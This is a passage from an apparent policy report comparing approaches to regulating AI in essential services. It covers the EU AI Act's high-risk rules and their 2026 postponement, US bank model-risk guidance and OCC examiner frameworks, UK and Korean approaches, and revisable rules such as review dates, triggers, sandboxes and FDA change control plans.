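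Finally, the provider must report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health or property, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If the bank discovers that its tool has been unlawfully giving women lower scores, it must report this within 15 days. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These periods start when the provider or operator becomes aware of the incident, so a bias that nobody looks for can go unreported for years.

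### When the supplier changes the model

Suppose the bank completes its assessment in January 2028, and in April the supplier withdraws the model and offers a newer one. The bank must repeat the assessment if the switch is a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

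A change of purpose is fairly easy to recognise. If the bank starts using the tool to set health insurance premiums, it needs a new assessment. A new model for the same purpose is harder to judge, because it could be more accurate on average and still treat one group of applicants worse. The bank has to test the new model to know whether the tool still complies.

Under the Act, if a system continues to learn while in use, changes that the provider specified in advance, assessed and documented do not count as substantial modifications. The bank could try to plan for replacement models in a similar way. Its documentation might allow a new model only if it performs at least as well as the old one on the same 5,000 past applications, does not widen differences in approval rates between groups, and can be swapped back within an hour.

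It is unclear whether regulators would accept such a plan. The Act's rule on learning systems does not obviously cover a replacement model from a supplier, and the regulator would have to trust a test for a model that does not exist yet. If regulators refuse, a bank whose supplier releases three models a year would have to do three new assessments a year or stay on an old model until the supplier withdraws it. If they accept vague plans, the bank could replace the most important part of the tool without properly checking that it still treats applicants fairly. A precise plan with demanding tests seems better, and guidance on what it must contain becomes more important as models change faster.

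### Keeping the list up to date

The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law. A new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose a risk at least as great as the uses already on the list. The Commission reviews the list every year. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, have three months to object to an amendment, or six if they extend the period. The Commission can also remove uses that no longer pose a significant risk and change the exemptions in Article 6(3).

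Because the list describes uses, not abilities, it is more likely to become outdated when organisations give AI new kinds of work than when models improve. An agent that orders treatment chemicals for a waterworks probably does not count as a safety component today. If such agents proved dangerous, the Commission could add them under critical infrastructure. Adding a use outside all eight areas would require an amendment to the Act.

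### From August 2026 to December 2027

The rules for Annex III uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, two years after the Act entered into force, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. European standards bodies were supposed to turn the general requirements into technical standards in the meantime. A provider that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. But the standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

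In November 2025, the Commission proposed to link the start of the rules to the availability of standards. The rules for Annex III uses would apply six months after the Commission confirmed that adequate standards or other support existed, and those for products twelve months after. Without that confirmation, the rules would apply on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for products.

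Parliament and the Council dropped the link and made the two final dates fixed. According to BEUC's *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026), Parliament voted for the change on 16 June 2026 and the Council adopted it on 29 June. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, since a bank could otherwise have had only six months' notice. However, if the standards are late again, lawmakers will have to either let the rules apply without them or postpone the rules a second time.

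Lawmakers argued that applying the rules without standards or national authorities in place would add costs that outweighed the benefit of keeping the original date. The financial industry agreed. AFME, a European financial markets association, called a delay its highest priority in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The argument has some force, because a bank that assessed its credit tool in August 2026 would have had to guess what accuracy regulators expected and might have had to redo much of the work when the standards arrived.

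Critics thought the delay would harm consumers. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns for financial rules in the public interest, described the Commission's approach as "deregulate to accelerate" in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). He warned that a biased model could deny someone a loan, or that an insurer could charge them more because of predicted illness, without their knowledge or consent. The campaign group Liberties objected that the Commission had skipped an impact assessment while delaying protections in areas such as hospital care and welfare. BEUC, which represents consumer organisations, also opposed the delay, although it acknowledged that the stricter rules for credit scoring and insurance remained.

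Norwood was warning about the delay as part of a wider package that would also have loosened restrictions on data. Loan applicants keep some protection under data protection and discrimination law, but until December 2027 the AI Act will not require the bank to test its tool for accuracy and bias, keep logs or assess the effects on applicants' rights.

The lack of standards is a good reason to postpone a test of accuracy, but a bank doesn't need a technical standard to appoint a trained overseer, save its logs or tell applicants that it uses AI. Lawmakers postponed these duties too. They could have started them on time, although operators would have had to work without the instructions that providers must eventually supply, and in some countries without a regulator to answer to. The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applied. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work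 with AI understood it sufficiently, and now have to take measures to support that understanding.

The delay could have lasting effects because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems that enter service before the new start date, unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but private companies have no such deadline. A bank that launches its credit tool in November 2027 could use it for years without the assessment. BEUC's *Next steps AI Omnibus* (2026) opposed extending this grace period.

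The exemption rewards companies that launch early and then leave the design unchanged, which could lead to the lock-in that early rules are meant to prevent. Rapid progress may limit the problem, since few banks will want to rely on a 2027 model in 2030. But this helps only if regulators treat a new underlying model as a significant design change.

### South Korea's lighter rules

South Korea's AI Basic Act is lighter than the EU's rules and took effect sooner, on 22 January 2026. Its "high-impact" category resembles the EU's high-risk one and covers fields such as energy, drinking water, health care, transport, loan decisions and public services. Companies must manage the risks of such AI, explain its results as far as technically possible, have people supervise it and keep records of these measures. The largest fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not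 to impose fines for at least a year. In the EU, a large company that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A large Korean bank could easily afford the maximum fine, so it may have little financial reason to comply. But South Korea will have almost two years' experience of applying its rules by the time the EU's high-risk rules take effect.

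## The case for existing law and learning from use

The EU took more than three years to agree on its rules for high-risk AI, then postponed most of them before they could apply. Some people conclude that governments should begin by enforcing existing law rather than writing AI-specific rules. They argue that existing law already makes the operator of an essential service responsible for the results of its work, whether a person or a model made the mistake. They want regulators to watch how services use AI and write a new rule when they find a harm that the law misses.

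Much of this case comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change whole economies, and they expect people and organisations to stay in control of it. The Trump administration favours light regulation mainly because it wants American companies to keep their lead. A June 2026 White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, cites the president's plan to remove "onerous regulations". Narayanan and Kapoor would keep more regulation than that phrase suggests, and they call the choice between regulating AI and spreading its use a false trade-off.

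### Responsibility for outcomes

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most high-risk sectors already have strict rules that apply whether or not a company uses AI. If a waterworks puts too much chlorine in the supply, it breaks drinking-water standards no matter who or what chose the dose. A rule about the result doesn't need rewriting when a supplier replaces its model. It also leaves the utility free to choose the safeguards that suit its plant.

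Supporters of early limits worry that competition will push operators into giving AI too much authority. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that companies in many industries, including meatpacking, steamboats and mining, cut corners on safety until regulators made them bear the cost. They also cite self-driving cars, where Waymo moved cautiously and now leads the market, while Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind, largely because it lost its licence. This is some evidence that companies can profit from being careful. But regulators could revoke Cruise's licence only because the government had required one in advance.

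Holding operators responsible for outcomes works best when people can see the harm and trace its cause. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport, where a crash quickly damages the company's reputation, with social media, where researchers still dispute what harm recommendation algorithms do and regulators have been slow to act. Essential services include both kinds of case. A burst water main, like a crash, is easy to see. If a model wrongly refuses a reduced tariff to several thousand households, the harm is harder to detect because no single household can see the pattern. Existing law may forbid the refusals, but it does little for these households unless someone checks for patterns across the decisions.

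### Learning from harm

Some faults are very hard to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health software company Epic meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. The tool had learned to use whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis as a signal, so some of its apparent accuracy in testing came from cases doctors already knew about. A legislator drafting a law on medical AI would probably not have thought of that error, but once researchers have found it, a regulator can tell every hospital to look for it.

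The same approach produced some of the safety rules in financial markets. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators added curbs such as circuit breakers, which pause trading. Narayanan and Kapoor use this case to argue that governments can and must regulate dangerous new uses of AI as they arise.

However, somebody has to suffer the harm first. Investors can recover from an afternoon of losses more easily than a patient can recover from untreated sepsis. A hospital can learn about a new tool without exposing patients to the full risk, for instance by running it for a month without showing doctors its alerts, then comparing those alerts with the diagnoses. Learning from use is therefore compatible with requiring a trial before anyone relies on the tool.

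Learning from use also depends on someone collecting the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, draws on news reports, so it misses whatever journalists don't cover. They want governments to require reports of harmful events, protect whistleblowers and fund research into how AI fails in practice. Some of these measures would create new legal duties. A government that passed no new rules, even on reporting, would be waiting for information that operators have little reason to give it.

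### How much time there is to learn

Waiting is safer if services adopt AI slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor studied about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, in fields such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old, and none used the type of model behind modern chatbots. They also note that factories gained little from electric motors for almost forty years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work.

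Figures on how many organisations use AI can make adoption look faster than it is. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI. Most used it only occasionally, so it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. A bank that has bought an AI assistant may likewise be far from depending on it.

But Narayanan and Kapoor attribute slow adoption in dangerous work partly to regulation, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and the EU's AI Act. If rules are part of why hospitals adopt AI slowly, slow adoption is weak evidence that hospitals need no rules. They also accept that safety regulation would be harder if adoption became too fast for regulators to act in time, though they had seen no such case in high-stakes work when they wrote the essay. Thapa and colleagues' more recent account describes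 AI spreading through infrastructure but doesn't measure how much work AI does there.

### The cost of acting too early

A rule that delays a useful tool can also harm people. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, expects AI to help banks detect fraud, resist cyber attacks and offer services to more people. A regulator may underestimate the harm from delay because nobody reports an incident when a bank fails to stop a fraud that a better tool would have caught.

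Early rules can also classify AI systems badly. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise laws that label a whole field, such as insurance or welfare benefits, as high-risk. In a benefits office, one system might decide who gets money while another converts scanned letters into text. The difference in risk between those two tasks may be larger than the difference between benefits and another field. The EU's exemptions for narrow procedural tasks partly answer this criticism, though deciding what qualifies can be hard.

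Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar objection to laws that classify every decision as either automated or not. Suppose a bank lets a system approve small loans, with staff checking a random sample and every unusual case. If the law treats this system like one that nobody checks, the bank has less reason to pay for the staff. These objections are arguments for drafting rules carefully, and Narayanan and Kapoor say explicitly that they are not arguments against regulation. They support waiting mainly where a government doesn't yet know enough to make the right distinctions.

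### How US regulators supervised bank models

Banking is a good test of this position because American banks relied on statistical models long before chatbots existed, and examiners from the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) already inspect how banks manage risk. For fifteen years their main reference was *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), often called SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve wrote with the OCC.

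The two agencies defined a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. They were concerned that a model could be wrong, or that staff could use a sound model for something it was not designed to do.

A bank might use a model to estimate how many of its borrowers will default. The agencies expected the bank to have the model critically tested by people who had neither built nor used it, a practice they called "effective challenge". These reviewers needed an incentive to find faults, the skill to recognise them and enough influence to get them fixed. They would start with the model's design and the evidence behind it. Once the model was in use, they would monitor whether the bank's products or customers had changed and compare the model's predictions with what happened. If the model predicted that 3% of borrowers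 would default and 5% did, the bank might have to adjust the model, rebuild it or restrict its use.

The bank was supposed to keep an inventory of all its models and review each one at least once a year. Its board had to ensure that the overall risk stayed within limits it was willing to accept. The same principles applied to models the bank bought from a supplier.

Because SR 11-7 did not depend on a particular technique, banks could apply it to new statistical methods without waiting for new guidance, which is a point in favour of relying on existing supervision. But SR 11-7 suits language models less well, because an assistant that drafts replies to complaints makes no numerical prediction that a reviewer can later compare with the result. In a footnote, the agencies asked banks to have a rigorous control process for methods outside the guidance's definition of a model, but left the details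 to the banks.

### The 2026 replacement

The three agencies replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2. In a bulletin to banks, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC cited supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. It wanted each bank to concentrate on the models that could do the most damage. In *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell compare the new guidance with the old and expect the changes to reduce the burden on banks.

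| Subject | 2011 guidance | April 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Methods covered | Quantitative methods in general | Only complex ones, excluding simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules |
| Generative AI and AI agents | Written before modern generative AI | Excluded |
| Banks covered | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with assets above $30 billion |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
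| The board | Sets a bank-wide approach and reviews policies every year | No specific duties; the bank should have clear roles and accountability |
| Models from suppliers | Get evidence from the supplier, validate the model and plan for disruption | Understand and monitor the model; no explicit call for a contingency plan |
| Failure to follow the guidance | Unclear consequences | No criticism from supervisors for this alone |

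In a footnote, the agencies excluded generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". They did not explain further, but the old methods have obvious weaknesses for these systems. Reviewers cannot easily test every answer a language model might give, and the supplier may replace the model before they finish testing it. Detailed instructions written in April could also have been out of date by the autumn.

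Even so, the exclusion oddly left a large bank with federal guidance for a well-understood credit formula but none of that kind for an agent that could send payments. The agencies' reason for waiting also implies no end date, since AI may keep changing rapidly for many years. Novelty is a weaker justification for dropping the explicit call for contingency plans, because a bank needs a fallback for a supplier's model whether the technology is old or new.

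### The duties that still apply

Existing rules still limit how banks can use AI agents. According to the Federal Reserve, banks should use their general risk management and governance to set controls for any tool that the guidance leaves out. Supervisors can still act if poor management of a model leads a bank to break the law or engage in "unsafe or unsound practices". Some duties are much more specific. For example, banks must tell regulators about a serious breach within 36 hours (Pape, 2026, *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*).

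Suppose a bank lets an agent handle disputed card payments and refund up to $200 without approval. If the agent treats some customers unlawfully, the bank is responsible. If the agent lets an intruder into the payment system, the 36-hour limit may apply. But before anything goes wrong, the bank has to decide for itself how to test the agent, how often to review it and whether $200 is too much.

In April, the agencies promised to ask banks and the public "in the near future" for information about model risk, including the use of generative AI and AI agents. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned on 9 July. It is unclear whether the agencies have published it since. A delay would matter more for this position than for most others, because learning from use requires regulators to find out how AI is being used.

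The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The US government now uses "super intelligence" as its term for AI, following an executive order in the autumn, so the term doesn't imply that the banks have machines more intelligent than people. The framework (OCC, 2026) applies mostly to generative AI and agents, because the April guidance already covers other models.

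The framework's main principle is that controls should depend on what could go wrong, not on how advanced the technology is. The OCC points out that a simple agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Supporters of early limits make a similar argument for limiting permissions. The two groups disagree less about good practice than about whether to make it compulsory.

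An examiner could ask to see a record of the refund agent's purpose, the systems it can reach and the actions it can take. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarizes these points. The examiner could also ask whether a person approves each refund or only monitors the agent, and whether that person has a practical way to stop it. If a mistake could do serious damage, the bank might need to show that it has tested a fallback. These are considerations for examiners, and the firm stresses that the OCC framework contains no enforceable requirements and creates no new expectations for banks.

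State regulators have done something similar. They supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September 2026 their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk levels that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners can use their existing tools to make banks operate AI safely, even though the federal guidance did not set rules.

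That depends on what examiners can do when a bank ignores them. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged federal regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks formally. She worries that these policies could obstruct the oversight that new AI risks require. An examiner who thinks the refund agent has too much authority can no longer criticise the bank solely for departing from model guidance. They may have to show that the bank's practice is unsafe or illegal, which is difficult before it has caused a loss. A government that wants to rely on existing supervision has to leave supervisors enough power to intervene early.

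In September 2026, a group of state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) describes them as wanting Congress to go further, in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which had left AI agents out of their guidance all year.

### Strong models for defenders

Cyber security provides another argument against restricting AI in essential services. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI models to fuzzers. These programs feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to find ones that make it fail, and they have been far better at this than people for years. Anyone can download and use them, including criminals, but defenders benefited because they had better access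 to their own systems and could repair the faults they found.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting AI models would gain a few months at best, since freely downloadable models are not far behind the most capable ones. They want that time used to help hospitals, schools, power grids and small public bodies test their systems. They don't expect this to be painless, and they admit that governments have a poor record of investing in resilience because it requires money and cooperation between many agencies.

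A small hospital that receives a list of 400 flaws may be unable to repair them if it has only two technicians and a scanner whose manufacturer no longer issues updates. The argument for using AI models in defense also doesn't count against every rule on their use, since much defensive work can be done without giving a model control over equipment.

President Trump adopted part of the case for defenders in an executive order on 2 June 2026, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told agencies to design a voluntary arrangement for the models with the strongest cyber abilities. It has several steps:

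1. Agencies develop a classified test of these abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government can choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

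The order also directs CISA to help operators, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A new clearinghouse, in which companies take part voluntarily, is supposed to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. The agencies had 30 days, until 2 July, to set up the clearinghouse and issue guidance on access to tools, and until 1 August to design the voluntary arrangement. The order's usefulness will depend on whether small operators get help with repairs in addition to warnings.

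Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a compulsory licence or approval for new models. He had postponed an earlier version on 21 May because he feared it would endanger the American lead over China, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine found only one substantive difference between the versions, which is that the earlier one gave the government 90 days of access instead of 30. They also wonder how voluntary the arrangement will be in practice, since officials could use their early access to press developers for concessions. Some senators and campaign groups would prefer Congress to make the reviews compulsory.

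The order has no rules about how a bank or utility should use AI in its own work. A water company could receive early access to a model, repair its billing software and then give an agent control of the pumps without breaking any condition in the order. Any limits on the agent's control of the pumps would have to come from existing safety law.

### The UK's version

The UK's financial authorities have also relied on rules they already had. On 15 May 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber security. They judged that frontier models could already hack better than a skilled practitioner, and do so faster and at lower cost.

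The authorities told financial firms to make sure their boards understand these risks, to repair weaknesses faster, and to check the outside software they depend on. They also told firms to limit access to their systems and be able to recover quickly from an attack. In a footnote, they added that they did not intend to set new expectations. They were applying existing rules on operational resilience, which concern a firm's ability to keep important services running through a disruption.

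This shows the advantage of general rules. A firm that must already be able to recover from disruptions has to prepare for those that AI causes, and regulators did not need a new law to say so. However, the statement is mostly about attackers who use AI, so it offers little help to a bank that wants to know how carefully it must check its own model's decisions about customers.

The House of Commons Treasury Committee had raised that problem in a January 2026 report, summarised in A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI* (2026). More than 75% of UK financial firms were using AI, and the committee thought the authorities' "wait-and-see" approach could expose consumers and the financial system to serious harm. It asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how consumer protection rules apply to AI. It also asked the FCA to say what senior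 managers must do to satisfy themselves that an AI system is safe, since UK rules can hold them personally accountable for harm. The committee also proposed stress tests for market shocks that AI might cause, and faster use of the Treasury's existing powers over major AI and cloud suppliers.

None of these proposals requires a new AI law. The committee criticised the authorities for failing to use or explain the powers they had, so its criticism is compatible with relying on existing law, provided that regulators explain what the law means in practice. A manager who doesn't know how much checking is enough may do too little, or reject a useful tool to be safe.

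### Supervision without new rules

Supervisors can sometimes respond faster than legislators. By 12 June 2026, US regulators had begun to ask about AI during routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. Four months later, their questions were more pointed. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, that three leading US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks about their use of advanced models. The questions covered AI agents in cyber defence, Chinese technology and whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems.

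In Europe, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. Supervisors feared that AI could disrupt financial markets sooner than they had expected. An executive at a large European bank was worried about major damage within six months. Anand and colleagues relied on anonymous sources, so outsiders cannot tell how many banks the supervisors contacted or what those banks changed as a result.

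Confidential talks between a supervisor and a company can suit a fast-moving technology. A supervisor can ask one bank about an AI agent that no other bank uses, and drop the question if the bank withdraws the agent. But other operators learn little from the answers unless the supervisor publishes them in some form, and customers cannot check whether the bank kept its promises. Banks also have examiners who can demand documents and return the next year, whereas a small water utility or local benefits office may have no inspector who knows enough about AI to ask the right questions, even if existing law makes it fully responsible for the outcome.

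## The case for rules written to be revised

A third group wants governments to legislate early but write the rules so that regulators can loosen or tighten them as evidence comes in. This group shares the worry that services will soon depend on AI, and expects the first version of any rule to be wrong in places.

Xavier (2026) makes this case for government bodies in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*. He starts from what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma", which is similar to the Collingridge dilemma. He argues that institutions should act on the best evidence they have, state what they are unsure about, monitor the results and revise their controls. He has not tested this framework in practice, so its value depends on the specific mechanisms that such a law could use.

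Suppose a benefits office uses an AI agent to update claims when households report a change in rent or income. At first, the law requires an official to approve every update. The legislature expects this requirement to become unnecessary, or perhaps too weak, but it doesn't know when.

### Review and expiry dates

The simplest way to build revision into a rule is to set a date. With a review date, the regulator must reconsider the approval requirement after, say, two years, but the requirement stays in force until someone changes it. A sunset clause sets an expiry date instead, so the requirement lapses after two years unless the legislature renews it.

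With an expiry date, whoever wants to keep a rule has to justify renewing it. That suits a burdensome rule based on the weaknesses of current models, such as a ban on using language models for certain decisions. An expiry date is a poor choice for a rule that requires a fallback, because the office will need the fallback however good the models become.

Expiry dates also invite lobbying. Suppliers and large operators know what they would gain if the approval requirement lapsed, and they can prepare for the date. Households whose payments the agent wrongly stopped may not know an agent was involved. Because the rule lapses unless a vote renews it, opponents only have to delay the vote, which is much easier than winning it.

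A review date avoids this problem, but a regulator can review a rule superficially and leave it in place for years after it is outdated. One remedy is to make the regulator publish specific evidence by the review date, such as how many of the agent's errors officials caught, along with its reasons for keeping or changing the rule. Companies would still lobby, but they would gain nothing from delay alone.

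Xavier proposes reviews every three or six months, covering incidents, near misses, new model versions and changes in how much the system does by itself. A legislature cannot reopen a statute that often, but it can put the lasting duty in the statute and let the regulator set the details, such as the largest payment an agent may change without approval.

### Triggers

A trigger changes the rule when a specified event happens. Xavier suggests "if-then" conditions, so that certain AI abilities, patterns of incidents or signs of misuse would automatically lead to tighter access, independent review, more human oversight or suspension. For example, the benefits agent might lose its power to reduce payments if it wrongly cuts off more than five households in a month. Everyone knows the consequence beforehand, and officials don't have to persuade the supplier to accept it during an emergency.

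The difficulty is choosing what to measure. Lawmakers might apply stricter controls to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, since this is fairly easy to count. But Xavier points out that recent gains have also come from further training after the main run and from giving models more computing time to answer each question. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing the threshold.

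Incident counts can discourage reporting, because an office that must stop using its AI agent after the sixth reported error has a reason to report only five. Counts are also misleading when workloads differ, since six errors in 100,000 claims is a far better record than three in 1,000. Regulators can instead use error rates and check them against evidence that the office does not control, such as successful appeals and random audits.

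Any single measure can mislead, so it makes sense for a regulator to tighten a rule after one bad sign but loosen it only after several good ones. Tightening a rule by mistake means officials spend a few weeks approving updates that didn't need approval, whereas loosening it by mistake may cause families to miss their rent. This reasoning is weaker where the AI itself protects people, as with a tool that detects intruders in a hospital network, because switching it off is also dangerous.

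### Permissions widened in stages

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners already advise organisations to extend an agent's independence in reversible steps, and a law could attach conditions to each step. The benefits agent might begin by drafting updates for officials to make. It could then make updates that an official has approved, and later make small updates alone while officials check a sample. The office would have to show that the agent had performed well enough at one stage before moving it to the next.

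Good performance at one stage may not predict performance at the next. While officials approve every update, they correct the agent's mistakes on unusual cases before those mistakes can affect anything else. Once the agent works alone, an error in March can become part of the record it relies on in April. Claimants may also discover which phrases get an update accepted. The first weeks of each stage should have extra checks, even if the agent did well in the previous one.

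### Supervised trials

Regulators can also learn from a regulatory sandbox, a time-limited trial in which a company tests a new product under official supervision. The EU's AI Act provides for sandboxes, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed separate ones for medical devices. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) welcomes the idea as a way to test AI that keeps adapting and does not fit the normal rules.

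They also see three problems. The proposal does not explain how the medical sandboxes would work alongside those in the AI Act. Its definition of clinical data leaves out evidence from sandboxes, so a company could complete a successful trial and then struggle to use the results to get its device approved. A sandbox also covers one project for a limited time, so other companies benefit only if policymakers use what they learn to change the general rules.

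The UK's Financial Conduct Authority runs a scheme called AI Live Testing, in which firms try AI under real market conditions. The FCA chose eight firms for its second group, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, and they began testing in April 2026 (FCA, 2026). They are testing agents that make payments, tools that give customers insights into their credit scores, and systems that detect money laundering. The FCA and Advai, an AI testing specialist, help the firms manage and monitor the risks. The FCA plans to publish an evaluation in early 2027.

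The FCA selected the firms from those that applied, so they are probably more careful than average. They also get expert help that others will lack. An agent that behaves well in these trials may do worse at a small lender with no specialist staff. The FCA prefers to rely on existing rules, so its scheme also shows that trials can suit a government that doesn't want to legislate.

### The FDA's change control plans

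American medical device law already has a rule that allows for change. Manufacturers normally need the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A company that retrains an AI diagnostic tool twice a year could need a review each time. Freyer and colleagues report that similar requirements in Europe often lead manufacturers to sell AI that never changes.

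Under a law Congress passed in December 2022, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) together with a medical device, and changes that follow the plan need no further application (U.S. Code, *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*). The FDA had accepted its first plans as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), so the law formalised something regulators had already tried.

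FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three documents that a manufacturer should file:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and its expected effect on performance. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes pass marks that the manufacturer sets in advance, and it keeps the test data separate from the training data.
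- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

The plan for a tool that looks for collapsed lungs in X-rays could cover retraining on new images, accepting images from another make of scanner, or improving performance for a particular group of patients. It could not add cancer detection, because changes must stay within the device's intended use. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, but it suggests setting clear limits on them.

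If the retrained tool passes its tests, the manufacturer records the results, updates the instructions and releases the new version without asking the FDA. If the tool fails, or the manufacturer wants a different change, the company will probably need a new review. Changing the plan usually requires a review too. A significant departure from the plan can make the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can ask a court to stop sales.

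Congress also guarded against gradual decline. Many manufacturers get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version the FDA reviewed. Otherwise, a series of small changes that no regulator had examined could become the standard for the next product.

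Developers have already updated Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, under such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the original's accuracy targets on patients whose data the developers had not used for training. They also checked that it performed no worse than the old version for different groups of patients.

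Few manufacturers have used these plans so far. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found them in only 43 of the 794 AI devices (5.4%) that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, 12 of 86 records mentioned one, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026). Some manufacturers may have no changes to make, and others may be unable to predict theirs. Freyer and colleagues add that, in the American experience, the freedom a plan gives depends on what the regulator will accept.

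### Plans for models that someone else controls

The manufacturer of the X-ray tool decides when to retrain it, but if the tool used a general-purpose model from an outside supplier, the supplier would decide when and how to change the model. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that manufacturers may have little access to information about such a model. A plan to "adopt the supplier's next model" would not be as specific as the FDA recommends. Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) describes another gap in the rules: manufacturers have to recheck a device when they change its design, but the performance of generative AI can drift without such a change.

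On 18 August 2026, the FDA asked for advice on these problems in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that does not change its policy. The agency would test the finished device, not the underlying model alone. After an update, the manufacturer might repeat the original tests, possibly under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The FDA also suggests that model suppliers could voluntarily give it confidential information, including commitments to announce updates. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA acknowledges that suppliers have limited incentive to do so.

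The paper also raises the more far-reaching question of whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. New tools would be available sooner, but patients would bear more of the risk while the evidence accumulated. Lenz says the FDA has offered to do this in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to do it in practice.

PCCPs seem to suit narrow products built on general-purpose models. If a model sorts patients' messages into six categories, the manufacturer can test a replacement model on the same messages. An assistant that answers any medical question is much harder to retest. *Foundation Models for Medical Imaging* (2026) makes a similar point about models that serve many tasks and argues that they need their own regulatory methods. The EU's AI Act also lets providers plan some changes in advance, but *Governing medical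 AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the plan must be.

### Proving that an agent rarely makes mistakes

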